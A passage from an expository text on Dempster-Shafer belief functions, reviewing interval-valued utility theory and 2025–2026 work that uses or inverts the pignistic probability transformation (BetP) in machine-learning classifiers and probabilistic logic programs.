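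*Application of belief functions to medical image segmentation* (2022) makes the choice between the lower and upper values depend on the task and the decision-maker's attitude. Denœux and Shenoy's interval-valued utility theory goes further and does not require a single value. It assigns each act an interval, and one act is preferable to another only if both ends of its interval are at least as high. For example, a person who gives the lower value a weight between 0.5 and 0.7 values the ticket on h2 at between 0.22 and 0.36. The ticket on h1 is worth 0.30, so the theory gives no preference between them. This lack of preference faithfully reflects the evidence, but a district attorney or an automatic system that must act still needs a way to choose.

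### Work from 2025 and 2026

Machine-learning researchers have mostly adopted BetP while also keeping the belief function. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes classifiers that output a belief function over the possible labels. BetP supplies the prediction, and the entropy of BetP measures the randomness in the data. The size of the set of compatible distributions measures the model's ignorance, which BetP alone would not show. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also presents BetP as the distribution to use with expected utility. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) applies BetP to choose a class from the belief masses. Because these systems use BetP to make the final decision, as Smets intended, its failure to commute with Dempster's rule does not affect them.

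*Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) keeps the belief and plausibility bounds instead of transforming them. In its urn example, the program computes a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.9 that a ball is red or yellow.

Two papers from 2026 study what BetP discards. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* uses a method that runs BetP backwards. Many belief functions have the same BetP, but only one has nested focal sets, each inside the next. For the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), that belief function puts 0.2 on the first answer, 0.2 on the first two and 0.6 on all three. Zhou and colleagues consider the whole family of mass functions that share one BetP and use a reversible operation to move between them. Recording a mass function's position in its family takes a number for every subset of the frame, so converting to BetP saves no storage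 if the analyst wants to be able to undo the conversion.
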